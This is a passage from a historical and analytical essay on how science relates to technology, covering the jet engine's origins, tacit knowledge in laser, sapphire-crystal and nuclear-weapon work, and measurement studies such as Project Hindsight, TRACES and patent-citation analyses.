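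Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, began thinking about jets in 1933. The noise and vibration of an airliner had spoiled flying for him, and he wanted an engine that burned smoothly and continuously. He also saw how a jet could avoid the propeller's limit. Arthur quotes his remark, which Constant had recorded, that air entering a duct could slow down before it reached any part sensitive to Mach number. The compressor blades therefore don't have to meet the air at the aeroplane's full speed.

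Two other Germans came to the jet engine more from the study of flight than from the study of engines. Herbert Wagner, who ran airframe development at Junkers, set up a jet project in 1936 and kept it secret from the company's engine division, which he thought too cautious. Helmut Schelp had studied the limits of high-speed flight before he joined the German Air Ministry, and he concluded that propellers would limit how fast aeroplanes could fly. From 1938, he and his colleague Hans Mauch pressed the engine companies to develop jets.

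Virginia Dawson disputes Constant's thesis in a history of the government's Cleveland engine laboratory that NASA (2023) has put online. She finds little evidence that the behaviour of propeller tips near the speed of sound influenced Whittle or von Ohain. In her view, neither man came from the tradition of adapting car engines, and this let them see that a compressor and a turbine made a simple, light engine well suited to flight. Whittle named three advantages of putting a gas turbine in an aeroplane. The cold air at altitude made it more efficient, the aeroplane's forward speed helped compress the air, and the turbine had to drive only the compressor, leaving the rest of the energy for the jet.

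Dawson is probably right about propeller tips, at least for the inventors' first ideas. Whittle was still considering a turbine with a propeller in 1929, which is hard to explain if he had started from the failure of propellers. But his cadet paper supports a broader version of Constant's claim. Whittle used the physics of flight to work out what aeroplanes would need at speeds and heights they had not yet reached, and then looked for a suitable engine. He was not forced to do this by any failure of existing aeroplanes. Those with piston engines kept breaking speed records, and one reached 469 miles per hour in April 1939. The narrower version, in which the motive is an expected failure of propellers, fits Schelp best, but he was an organiser who arrived after the first patents.

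The theory was also available to many people who did nothing with it. In 1935 the leading aerodynamicists met in Rome to discuss flight near and beyond the speed of sound. Von Ohain said later that the meeting "should have scared the hell out of" the engine manufacturers, who paid no attention. A presumptive anomaly may give an engineer a reason to act, but it doesn't explain why one engineer does and another with the same information keeps improving piston engines.

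### Buckingham's calculation

Theory also led to the opposite conclusion. In 1922 the US Army's air service asked the Bureau of Standards whether jets could compete with propellers. The NACA published the answer the next year as *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, by Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the bureau. His scheme had no turbine; a piston engine drove a piston compressor, which fed a combustion chamber and a nozzle.

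He calculated how much fuel this device would burn for each horsepower of useful thrust. He compared it with an ordinary engine, assumed to burn half a pound of fuel per horsepower-hour, driving a propeller that was 70 per cent efficient "whatever the flying speed may be". Together they would burn 0.71 pounds per hour for each thrust horsepower. The last row below extends his formula beyond the speeds he considered.

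| Flight speed (mph) | Jet's fuel (pounds per thrust horsepower-hour) | Multiple of the propeller's fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.71 | 5.2 |
| 250 | 3.01 | 4.2 |
| 350 | 2.21 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 1.61 | 2.3 |

The pattern follows from the formula for a propeller's ideal efficiency, 2V/(U + V), which also applies approximately to a jet. Buckingham's jet left the nozzle at a speed U of about a mile a second, or 3,600 miles per hour. At a flight speed V of 250 miles per hour the formula gives 13 per cent, and at 500 it gives 24 per cent. The rest of the jet's kinetic energy is left in the air behind the aircraft.

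His calculations were sound for the scheme and speeds he assumed. He also estimated that below about 250 miles per hour, driving the compressor would take a bigger engine than driving a propeller. No aeroplane then flew faster than that, and he limited his conclusion to "such flying speeds as are now in prospect".

The assumption of a constant 70 per cent propeller efficiency was reasonable at 250 miles per hour but wrong at 500. Correcting it still does not make his device competitive on fuel, because by his formula a propeller at 500 miles per hour would have to fall to 31 per cent efficiency before the jet matched it. The turbojet succeeded because it also did away with the heavy piston machinery. Whittle's first flight engine weighed 623 pounds, gave 850 pounds of thrust and drove a small aeroplane at 334 miles per hour. If it still gave its full thrust at that speed, it was delivering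 about 760 horsepower. A piston engine that could deliver as much through a propeller weighed well over 1,000 pounds.

Buckingham had ruled out rotating compressors because he thought they couldn't compress the air enough. He wanted at least seven times atmospheric pressure, and preferably ten. Yet his own tables show that, with an equally efficient compressor, a pressure ratio of five would have required only about 6 per cent more fuel at 250 miles per hour. Improved compressors could have changed the answer here, and Griffith's report came out three years after Buckingham's.

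Later engineers remembered Buckingham's conclusion better than his assumptions. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of Hansen's history of the NACA's Langley laboratory, *Engineer in charge* (1986), recounts that the staff accepted Buckingham's verdict for more than a decade. In 1928 they turned down a naval officer's proposal for a gas-turbine jet. The aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs wanted some simple tests, but the engine specialists called the idea impracticable, and the head of the laboratory sided with them. Even Hansen writes that Buckingham had assumed huge, heavy turbines, although the 1923 calculation contains none.

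In 1939 Jacobs had a colleague redo the calculations for a speed of 500 miles per hour, and the laboratory decided that jets were worth reconsidering. But it chose a fan driven by a piston engine, with fuel burning in the duct behind it, and the military cancelled the project in 1943. Secrecy was partly to blame, since nobody had told the laboratory about the British and German turbojets. In *Missed Opportunities*, Negrel (1989) blames the NACA's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology.

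### Heat, soot and scarce metal

Whittle knew that a turbojet should work at high speed, but this was little help in building one. His combustion chambers overheated and warped, soot clogged the tubes that vaporised the fuel, and the gas came out hotter in some places than in others. Arthur argues that solving problems like these is often most of the work of invention. Whittle could not afford rigs to test the parts separately, so like Samuel Langley he had to test them all together. On its first run in April 1937, the engine raced out of control to 8,000 turns a minute before he could shut it down.

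Von Ohain had a rich backer in the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, and he put off the combustion problem by running his first engine on hydrogen, which burns easily. This let him show within a year that the compressor and turbine could work together. A later version that burned ordinary fuel powered the first jet flight on 27 August 1939.

Griffith's theory played little part in these first engines. He favoured axial compressors, in which air flows straight through rows of small blades. Whittle and von Ohain both chose centrifugal compressors, which fling air outwards from a spinning wheel, because they were easier to build and engineers already used them in superchargers. Dawson sees the supercharger as the main link between piston engines and turbojets. American engineers had also spent years developing alloys for turbines driven by hot exhaust gas. Axial compressors later took over,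 but for decades designers couldn't calculate the flow inside a row of blades, so they measured the air before and after it and relied on test data for what happened in between.

When governments chose which engine to produce, how easily an engine could be made mattered as much as its performance. In 1942 Germany had two jets of roughly equal thrust. Heinkel's weighed half as much as the Junkers 004 but was six months behind, and the Air Ministry chose the Junkers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) reports that the production version of the 004 used no nickel or cobalt and only five pounds of chromium, because Germany was short of all three. Its combustion chamber lasted only 25 to 50 hours. But the engine took 700 man-hours to build, against more than 3,000 for a piston engine, and Germany made about 5,000 of the jets.

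The historian Hermione Giffard puts such facts at the centre of *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016). She argues that histories of the jet give too much attention to Whittle and von Ohain and too little to the firms that developed and produced engines, and that Germany built so many jets largely because they were cheap. Philip Scranton, in a 2006 article subtitled "The Non-Linearity of US Jet Propulsion Development", describes engineers who built engines, broke them and redesigned them without fully understanding what had gone wrong. Neither account refutes Constant, who set out to explain why people began work on the turbojet, but both show that this beginning determined little of the finished engine.

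### When to believe a predicted failure

The propeller argument was strong because it rested partly on geometry. A blade tip can never move through the air more slowly than the aeroplane does, so no gearing or blade design could keep the tip well below the speed of sound on an aeroplane flying nearly that fast. Experiments had also begun to confirm the loss of efficiency. The proposed alternative avoided the problem because an intake can slow the air before it reaches the blades.

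Even so, the argument was less complete than it looks in hindsight. Drag on the wings also rises sharply near the speed of sound, so a better engine alone would not have made aeroplanes much faster. Sweeping the wings back delays this rise, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that nobody had suggested doing so when the jet was first conceived. They call it fortuitous that swept wings and the jet arrived at about the same time. Propellers also worked at higher speeds than engineers had expected. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber, which first flew in 1952, reaches about 900 kilometres per hour (250 metres per second) with very powerful turbines driving large, slow-turning propellers.

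Chip-making supplies a clearer case of a predicted failure that didn't happen. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a pattern, and the smallest feature they can print is roughly

kλ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the rest of the process. With typical values from around 1980 (k = 0.8, λ = 436 nanometres, NA = 0.28), this gives about 1.2 micrometres. Many engineers expected the method to fail at about one micrometre, and companies spent heavily on X-rays as a replacement. In "Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary" (1995), the economist Rebecca Henderson showed how optical printing kept passing its supposed limits as lenses, materials and users' requirements changed. Manufacturers eventually reached a k of about 0.28, a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives 40 nanometres.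 The formula had been right all along, but the forecasters had treated three things that engineers could improve as if they were fixed.

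## Lasers, sapphire and nuclear weapons: skill that was not written down

Any trained engineer could follow the published argument that propellers would fail near the speed of sound, but the skills needed to build an engine that could replace them were much harder to pass on in print. Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for such skill, which people have not written down, or cannot fully write down, and which they pass on through practice and personal contact.

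The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi knew industry as well as the laboratory, and *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) notes that he co-owned several patents. He also had a political motive. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) explains that he feared state planning of science. Officials cannot direct research if only working researchers have the knowledge it depends on.

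In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) calls knowledge tacit if scientists can pass it on in person but cannot, or do not, put it into formulas, diagrams or instructions. Some of it is secret, because people keep the tricks of their trade to themselves. Some goes unsaid by accident, because the expert doesn't realise that a step matters or the learner doesn't know to ask about it. Some is knowledge that nobody can put into words. An expert may be able to demonstrate it, as with the right amount of grease on a thread, or may not know how he does it, as with forming sentences in his native language. Greater openness would reveal the secrets, and better understanding may turn unnoticed steps into instructions, but neither helps with skills that nobody can describe.

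### Copying a laser

In the 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. But in dense gas, an electric current tends to collapse into a spark instead of energising the gas evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it, so that each pulse ended before a spark could form. It announced the "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA, laser in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

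Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the TEA laser's spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory who else was working on it. He checked for others by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, but found none. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain. Because a laser either works or doesn't, he could easily tell when a laboratory had learned enough to build one.

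Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two attempts relied on learning from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

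Written instructions could also be more exact than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory made one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

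The papers may simply have been poor. Collins reports that the early articles were meant to do little more than establish priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article shows you have done something, but there is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one described his policy as telling the truth "but not the whole truth". These laboratories published but kept the useful details back, whereas Derek de Solla Price thought technologists avoided publishing.

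Secrecy can't explain every failure, because even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One builder said he had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Some groups failed even after visits at which nobody hid anything, and one British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser but could not get it to run.

The study therefore shows that the papers of the time were not enough to build the laser from, but it leaves open whether a better paper could have been. Collins wrote that someone might reinvent the laser without any help, and that the field suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. By 1974 a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the dimensions.

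### The ringing crystal

Collins's later study is better evidence, because it shows in detail what a group learned from a visit. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time after something sets them ringing. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They measure this property by the quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. At a frequency f, the size of the vibration halves in a time of

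(ln 2)Q / (πf)

The Russians reported a Q of up to 400 million at room temperature. At that Q, a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. Until 1999 the best Western result was about 50 million, which gives a time of under five minutes.

The difficulty is that energy also leaks into the thread that holds the crystal and into the remaining air. These losses add up:

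1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

If the Western crystals were as good as the Russian ones, a reading of 50 million meant that seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping through something other than the crystal. A high reading was more believable than a low one, because experimental mistakes can easily lose energy but can hardly add it. Even so, some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures or suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

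In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks without measuring a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group kept going because watching him work had led them to trust him. He came back in 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the group later did the same at Stanford with no Russian present.

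| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What the group learned from Checkhov | Why reading had not been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Very fine Chinese silk | The group did not know how much it mattered |
| Length of thread | Similar to that planned for the detectors | As short as possible | A Russian book had a diagram, but it could pass for a rough sketch |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the skin behind the ear | The book mentioned pork fat, but no words describe the right amount |
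| Vacuum | About two and a half hours of pumping before each run | About half as long for trial runs | Papers seldom describe trial runs |
| Patience | Accepted a value after a morning of similar results | Made tiny adjustments for days | Papers seldom say how hard a measurement was |

Some of this was in print, but readers couldn't tell which details mattered. Once Checkhov had shown them, they could write most of it down. The amount of grease was an exception. One member of the group could see from the ring of grease on a crystal that there was slightly too little, but couldn't give a figure.

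The visits were enough for Glasgow, but there may have been other ways to replicate the result. Collins mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire.

### Designers who learn by testing

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the idea further in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that if designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the ability could die out. After a gap of two generations, new designers would still have the textbooks, but they would have to reinvent much of the skill because the people who had it would be gone.

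They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff, mostly from the two American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate what happens, so someone has to judge when to trust the models. New designers developed this judgement by working beside experienced ones and comparing predictions with test results. One interviewee said that a physicist needed five years to become useful, and another put full training at about ten. In the late 1980s, by one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew, but had given up.

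Mackenzie and Spinardi's other main evidence was the history of earlier nuclear weapons programmes. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that some physicists expected the wartime American design work to be easy, but it took a staff of several thousand. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from a spy and tried to copy it, but took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and took longer too. When the United States opened a second laboratory in 1952, its staff could read the first laboratory's documents, but their first tests failed.

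This evidence is inconclusive. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own materials as well as a design, and the published record doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. The second American laboratory had deliberately tried something new. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that staff who supported a ban described the work in the same way, and so did computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim more for their programs.

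### How much does missing skill slow people down?

Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the Americans had. The first tests of the foreign programmes also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie concedes is evidence against a strong version of the argument. Part of the reply is that latecomers knew the task was possible. This knowledge was valuable but wasn't a skill. It gave them a reason to keep trying, much as trust in Checkhov did in Glasgow.

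Documents and machines can also replace skill. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, in the 1930s, building a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually required someone trained in the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Today companies can buy accelerators for industrial use.

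MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that bought equipment helps, but they cite Iraq as a case where it was not enough. Iraq's well-funded weapons programme bought a great deal abroad and had still not succeeded by 1991, partly for lack of skilled people. A bombing raid in 1981 had also set the programme back, which weakens the example, but the general point is sound. A machine saves its buyer from learning the skill built into it, but someone still has to know how to make the machine and how to use it for a new purpose.

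Dennis seems about right that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but doesn't stop a determined state. This also limits the claim that the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people would still know it was possible and that related industries would preserve some of the skills. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, along with changes to materials, institutions and attitudes.

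Their worry about skill fading without practice had a precedent. During a pause in American testing that began in 1958, some experienced staff left and the rest came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, the results showed they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The United States stopped testing again in 1992. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the laboratories have since used new computers and experiments to train successors, but confidence in the weapons still depends on expert judgement.

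### What a published theory gives its readers

Physics explains most of the hidden details in these cases, as a defender of the applied-science view could point out, but the builders usually worked out such explanations after something had failed. The long wire failed because of its inductance, and a long thread is more likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The builders already knew about inductance, but they didn't know that it mattered in that particular wire.

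The sapphire case raises a harder problem for the view, because measuring Q is science, and it depended on thread, grease and patience. The scientists needed craft skill to establish a fact about nature, so skill is not something that technologists add afterwards. Collins goes too far in calling the distinction between science and technology "too untidy to be useful", since the Glasgow group wanted to know a property of sapphire while some of the laser builders wanted a tool. But the two groups learned in much the same way.

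These studies also give reason to doubt that a published theory is equally available to everyone. In Vannevar Bush's example, nineteenth-century America built on European discoveries, but it could do so only because it had people able to use them. The skill a reader needs varies a great deal. An engineer who knows some algebra can use Carnot's limit on the day she reads it. Collins argues that algebra rests on unwritten skill too, such as knowing when two x's mean the same thing, but most readers learned that at school. The skill needed for a new experiment may exist in only one laboratory.

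Collins proposed an easy way to share some of this unwritten skill. Experimenters could report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. In his invented example, a measurement took about 165 runs over 17 months to get right, and later took about seven runs. A reader with those figures would know not to give up after 20 runs.

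## Counting what research contributed to innovations

Collins followed one laser and one crystal, and most historians in this debate have also studied one technology at a time. Another case might have led to a different conclusion. In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to address this problem by counting what research had contributed to several innovations. Project Hindsight, at the Defense Department, found that recent science had contributed very little directly to new weapons. TRACES, which the National Science Foundation commissioned in response, found that most of the research behind five civilian innovations had no practical aim. Both results, which people still quote, depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

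### Project Hindsight

By the mid-1960s, the Defense Department was spending well over a billion dollars a year on research and exploratory development, and its managers wanted to know what they were getting for it. They chose 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment to study, including a howitzer, sea mines, a transport aircraft and the Minuteman missiles. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, describes how teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that the older one had not used. The teams asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then traced it back through people and documents to its originator.

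The teams counted RXD events, each of which is a novel idea together with the work that first examined or tested it. Each team had about three months, and together they documented 710 events. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

Isenson and his colleagues classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. They defined science narrowly, as mathematics and the study of natural phenomena. They counted measurements of how a material or device behaves as technology if the purpose was to design something. Hodgkinson's tests of iron tubes and Durand's propeller curves would both be technology under this rule, so engineering science added nothing to the science total.

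They also divided science by motive. Directed science was meant to solve an assigned problem, and undirected science to extend knowledge for its own sake. In a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 0.3 per cent of all events, about two out of 710, came from undirected science.

The defence sector had paid for about 95 per cent of the events. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent roughly $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. Isenson reasoned that if weapons drew equally on all of this work, about 40 per cent of the useful knowledge should have come from outside the department's programmes. He concluded that the department could not rely on others to do its research. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the other $6 billion went on problems unrelated to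 weapons, and the teams counted only work used in weapons.

Almost no system owed most of its improvement to one or two events. Improving the howitzer took five to seven, and getting from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50. Many events happened after engineering development had started, including 41 per cent of those for the Lance missile and 60 per cent of those for Minuteman II. Lance, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Bullpup missile had all gone into development after mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. Designers had extrapolated from earlier systems, and they found out what they didn't know when the extrapolation failed.

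### What the teams did not look for

The preface to the final report acknowledges that the project had not studied "in any comprehensive way, the influence of science on the development of technology". This is a large gap, because people cite the study as evidence on that question.

Part of the gap arises because new systems were compared with their predecessors, and anything they shared was not counted, however much science it contained. For example, if a missile and its predecessor both relied on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, the discovery of those laws and equations was not counted as an event.

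The time window removed more research, because the teams generally traced technology back no further than about 1945, though they included some scientific events from as early as 1935. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. The window therefore covered most of the directed research but missed much of the undirected research. Isenson accepted that the project supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

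The window is still partly defensible, because the number of events fell towards the early end of the period. If older ideas had mattered a great deal to these upgrades, the number should have stayed high there, so the fall suggests that the teams were not missing a lot of slightly earlier work. But it doesn't show how much science already in the predecessor contributed, and it may partly reflect memory, since people probably remember the sources of recent ideas better than those of old ones.

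The teams found that fewer than 16 per cent of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and measurement, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Sherwin and Isenson suggested that undirected science enters technology mainly in condensed form, through general theories, handbooks and university courses. Price had reached much the same view by counting references in papers. Isenson thought it "hardly likely" that people who knew neither wave mechanics nor the theory of electrons in solids could have invented the transistor.

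To check the method, two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo. One team investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other, but its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's events, and the two samples had nearly the same distributions of funding, cost and type of organisation. This is good evidence that the counts were repeatable, but it does not show that the teams counted the right things, because both used the same definitions and time window.

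The study also had no control group. The teams traced successful equipment back to the research behind it, and did not study research that led nowhere. If 90 per cent of useful events came from directed research, that might be because directed research was the best investment, or because there was much more of it. To tell which, the department would have needed to know how much research of each kind it had funded, including the failures.

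### TRACES

The National Science Foundation pays for much of the research that Hindsight had found so little use for. It commissioned the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute to do a study of its own, the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers chose five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, ceramic materials that early computers used for memory
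- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

They traced the history of each innovation from as far back as they thought necessary, in some cases the 1850s, up to the innovation itself. The history of ferrites, for example, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to computers in the early 1950s.

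About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, done for knowledge without a practical goal. It was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Mission-oriented research, meant to provide information for a particular application, came later.

The timing data in TRACES suggest that the 20-year window explains only part of the disagreement. Twenty years before an innovation, about 70 per cent of the nonmission events had already happened, and 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 of every 100 events are nonmission, a 20-year window removes 49 of those and leaves 21. If the other 30 events all followed the timing of mission-oriented research, about 19 of them would remain. Nonmission research would then make up 21 of 40 events, or about 53 per cent. The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, because development work comes later still, but it would be far above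 Hindsight's 0.3 per cent, and even its 9 per cent for all science.

Most of the gap must therefore come from which cases each study chose and how it classified events. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing equipment, while TRACES studied things that were new. Two of the five TRACES innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are also tools for scientists, so scientists unsurprisingly did much of the work behind them. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

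### One history, six answers

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A company sells a heat detector in 1950 and a much better one in 1965. Ten events led to the second detector.

| Year | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Physicists notice that heat changes a crystal's resistance | Nonmission |
| 1920 | A theorist explains the effect | Nonmission |
| 1928 | Chemists find that impurities weaken it | Nonmission |
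| 1944 | A laboratory builds a detector from the crystal | Mission |
| 1949 | Engineers design a case for the first product | Development |
| 1956 | A university physicist finds a more sensitive crystal | Nonmission |
| 1960 | Engineers learn to grow the new crystal in quantity | Mission |
| 1961 | Engineers build a small cooler | Development |
| 1962 | Engineers build a quieter amplifier | Development |
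| 1963 | Engineers design a better seal | Development |

How much did nonmission research contribute? The facts stay the same in every row below.

| Method of counting | Nonmission share |
|---|---|
| All events behind the 1965 detector | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| The same, but only events since 1945 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| All events behind the 1950 detector | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Only what the 1965 detector added to the 1950 one | 1 of 5 (20%) |
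| The same, with the four engineering jobs counted as one project | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| The same five events, weighted by how much each improved the detector, if the new crystal provided four-fifths of the gain | 80% |

An agency could get a low figure by choosing the second row or a high one by choosing the last, without misreporting anything. The third and fourth rows come closest to what TRACES and Hindsight did. Both counts can be right, because one covers what had to happen before anyone could make a heat detector and the other covers what it took to make a better one.

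### How much is a transistor worth?

Hindsight gave every event the same weight. Critics of equal weighting, including the philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, usually point to the transistor. The teams recorded eight events in its history, not one as people sometimes say. These were about 1 per cent of the total, so the transistor counted for little more than the improvements to one howitzer.

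Isenson gave equal weight to each advance behind an innovation because he reasoned that the innovation needed all of them. He used the transistor as an example. A missile's guidance computer would gain little from transistors if its capacitors were large and leaky, its transformers had huge iron cores and its power came from lead batteries.

This argument shows that the missile needed every part, but not that every part was equally hard to replace. An engineer who couldn't get one kind of capacitor might have used another and accepted a slightly heavier computer. Without transistors, the engineer would have had to go back to vacuum tubes. The transistor was also useful in far more systems than most other advances. Isenson himself listed transistor technology among four groups of scientific events that stood out because so many systems relied on them.

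The classification by motive is just as questionable. All eight transistor events counted as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had practical aims. But an employer's reason for paying for research can differ from a physicist's reason for doing it. If the teams had classed those eight events as undirected, the number of undirected events would have risen from about two to ten, or from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of the total. A different judgement about this one laboratory would therefore have made the published figure about five times larger, though still small.

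### Needs, demand and budgets

Sherwin and Isenson also reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. Other studies in this period reached similar conclusions about commercial innovation. Many readers inferred that demand rather than science drives technical change.

The economists Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and objected that most of them confused demand with need. In economics, demand is the amount that buyers will take at a given price. Need is much vaguer, and because people's needs are almost unlimited, a need rarely explains why an innovation appeared when it did. Armies had long wanted to see in the dark, but the US Army's Starlight Scope, one of Hindsight's 20 systems, reached soldiers only in 1965, mainly because engineers' knowledge of how to make such things had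 improved. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand and the state of knowledge both matter, and that studies neglecting either will lead to bad advice.

Budgets depended on the advice. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, writing in *Science* in 1966, the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern about Hindsight's preliminary report before its release. The draft stated that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The published version stated that recent research had contributed most when it was oriented towards a purpose. The TRACES researchers worked closely with the foundation's staff.

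Each agency ended up with evidence for the kind of research it paid for. An agency chooses its study's question as well as the method, and the Defense Department naturally asked about weapons. I see no need to suspect dishonesty, since both studies published their definitions and Hindsight's final report is unusually frank about its weaknesses.

### Patents that cite papers

Researchers can now look for such links without interviewing engineers. A patent lists earlier work that bears on the invention, including scientific papers, and computers can match millions of these references to the papers.

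In "The Dual Frontier" (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They counted a patent that cites a paper as one step from science, a patent that cites that patent as two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 per cent of patents led back to at least one paper through citations, and that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation led forward to a patent. Most of the connected patents and papers were two to four steps from the other side. Those only one step away tended to be more influential in their own domain.

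These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that science and technology develop separately, but a patent can easily count as "connected" to science. Suppose only 5 per cent of patents cite a paper directly, and every patent cites ten others at random. A patent is within two steps of science if it or any of those ten cites a paper, which has a 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent, chance of happening. Within three steps there are 111 patents, and the chance is over 99 per cent. A long enough chain can connect almost anything, so the distance matters more than whether a link exists.

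A 2025 study shows that estimates of research's contribution can still vary widely depending on how a contribution is defined. In "What if NIH had been 40% smaller?", Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used reviewers' scores to identify grants that the US National Institutes of Health would probably not have made on a budget 40 per cent lower. Of the drugs approved since 2000, only a few per cent had a patent that acknowledged support from one of these grants, but just over half had a patent that cited at least one paper the grants had supported. The first figure leaves out most indirect influence, while the second includes papers that may have made no difference to the drug or that someone else might have written with other money.

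The applicant, a lawyer or a patent examiner may cite a paper because they think it relevant, even if the inventor had not read it before making the invention. Applicants may also cite a paper to explain the background or to argue that their invention differs from what the paper describes. In "Lens or Prism?" (2013), Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared patent citations with a survey of industrial laboratories. They found that citations to papers and other non-patent sources tracked firms' use of public research better than citations to patents did. But citations in general missed knowledge that passed through contracts and private contacts, and firms' patenting strategies distorted the record.

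Hindsight's data suggest how much a patent search could miss, since only 18 per cent of its events had led to a patent. In design work, 79 per cent of the ideas had passed from person to person and 21 per cent through written reports, while in science slightly more had passed through written reports. Military engineers had less reason to patent than a drug company does, so a patent search would probably miss less in medicine. It may miss just as much in fields where firms rely on secrecy.

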